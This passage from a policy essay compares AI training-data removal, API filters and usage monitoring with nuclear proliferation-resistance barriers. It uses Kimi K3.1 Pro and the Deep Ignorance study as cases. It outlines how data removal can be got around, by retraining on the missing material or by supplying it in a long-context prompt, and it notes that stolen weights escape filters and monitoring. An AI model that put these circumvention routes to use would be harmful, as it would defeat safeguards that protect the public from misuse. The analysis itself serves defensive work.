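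*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that data removal can withstand a fairly determined private attacker, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a state. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the models' original training, and a government could collect far more text and pay for a longer attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also much larger than O'Brien's models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot describes it as belonging to the class of models with 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as O'Brien's. An attacker would need much more hardware to retrain it, but large models also tend to learn more from each example, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

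Users can also get around data removal without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the request or let the model search for it. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, the equivalent of several long books, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so a user who had the right manuals could supply them. Finding those manuals would still be hard for secret or obscure knowledge, but easy for hacking techniques that anyone can look up.

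Data removal passes all three tests. It comes from the design, obstructs misuse, and would still work if the developer went out of business. It is the nearest AI equivalent to low-enriched fuel discussed here, and retraining the model on the missing material is equivalent to enriching the fuel further. But so far it is a weaker barrier than the nuclear one, because a user can get around it without retraining by supplying the missing material in a prompt, and low-enriched fuel has no comparable shortcut.

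It also has a drawback that API-only access avoids. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can lift a filter for a vetted team of cyber defenders. Moonshot can't restore the missing knowledge to the defenders' copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro without making it available to everyone who can obtain those copies.

### Does the label matter if both kinds are necessary?

INPRO's basic principle is that both intrinsic features and extrinsic measures are essential, and that "neither can be considered sufficient by itself". One might conclude that the distinction makes no practical difference, because a designer has to provide both kinds however the bundle counter is classified.

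The IAEA's 2012 study of the proposed South Korean fuel cycle, *INPRO Collaborative Project*, found that robustness depends on the whole system. It proposed measuring robustness by asking whether inspectors could meet their goals, and with what confidence. An assessor who can answer that doesn't need to label each part as intrinsic or extrinsic. The National Academies also found that officials had rarely used scoring systems based on lists of attributes, and that these systems had not revealed important new problems.

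But INPRO's principle describes what a complete system needs. It doesn't make the two kinds of barrier interchangeable, and a designer could satisfy its wording without gaining much. Suppose a plant has a bracket, which STR-332 counts as intrinsic, and an inspector's camera, which is part of an extrinsic measure. The plant nominally has one of each, but both become useless when the state expels the inspectors.

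The effect on risk can be large. Suppose two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, both fail in the same year 1% of the time:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Now suppose there is an 8% chance that the state ends inspections, which would disable both. In the other 92% of years each safeguard fails independently about 2.2% of the time, so its total chance of failure is still 10%. The chance that both fail is then about eight times as high as before:

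0.08 + (0.92 × 0.022²) ≈ 8%

A third safeguard that also depends on inspectors would leave this figure at about 8%, while one with the same 10% failure rate but no need for inspectors would reduce it to 0.8%. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one event can disable several barriers together. A designer can find out whether a new barrier belongs to that group by asking the question about institutions, but not from the label "intrinsic".

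Scherer and colleagues explain that, under INPRO, designers should trace the technically plausible ways of diverting material and cover them with complementary, redundant and diverse features. Two features that fail for the same reason are less diverse than they look.

The same reasoning applies to a hosted AI model. While only the developer holds the weights, filters, logs and usage monitoring are all useful because one may catch what another misses. If someone steals the weights, all three stop applying to the stolen copy, but that copy would still not have been trained on any material removed from the training data. A developer preparing for theft therefore gains more by removing such material than by adding another monitor to its own servers, if the removal works well enough to matter.

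Barriers of different kinds can also interfere with each other. Pilat gives the example of intense radiation, which makes nuclear material dangerous to steal but can make it much harder for inspectors to measure. An assessment that simply added up barriers would count the radiation as protection without accounting for its effect on inspectors' measurements.

Zentner warns that features which make a nuclear system more resistant don't justify relaxing safeguards on it or controls on its export. A developer might similarly treat data removal as a reason to publish a model's weights, and so give up all monitoring of how people use the copies. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it planned to publish the weights, AsiaOne reported. It had also released earlier models openly, so the data removal probably didn't cause this decision. But the provider's filters and logs wouldn't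 cover people who run their own copies, though the data removal would still be an obstacle for them.

Even a system with strong barriers of both kinds can fail. As Scherer and colleagues acknowledge, INPRO's assessments cover only the facilities a state has declared. They also leave out the state's intentions. A 2021 follow-up in the IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* series therefore cautions that a nuclear system can comply with the basic principle and still pose a proliferation risk.
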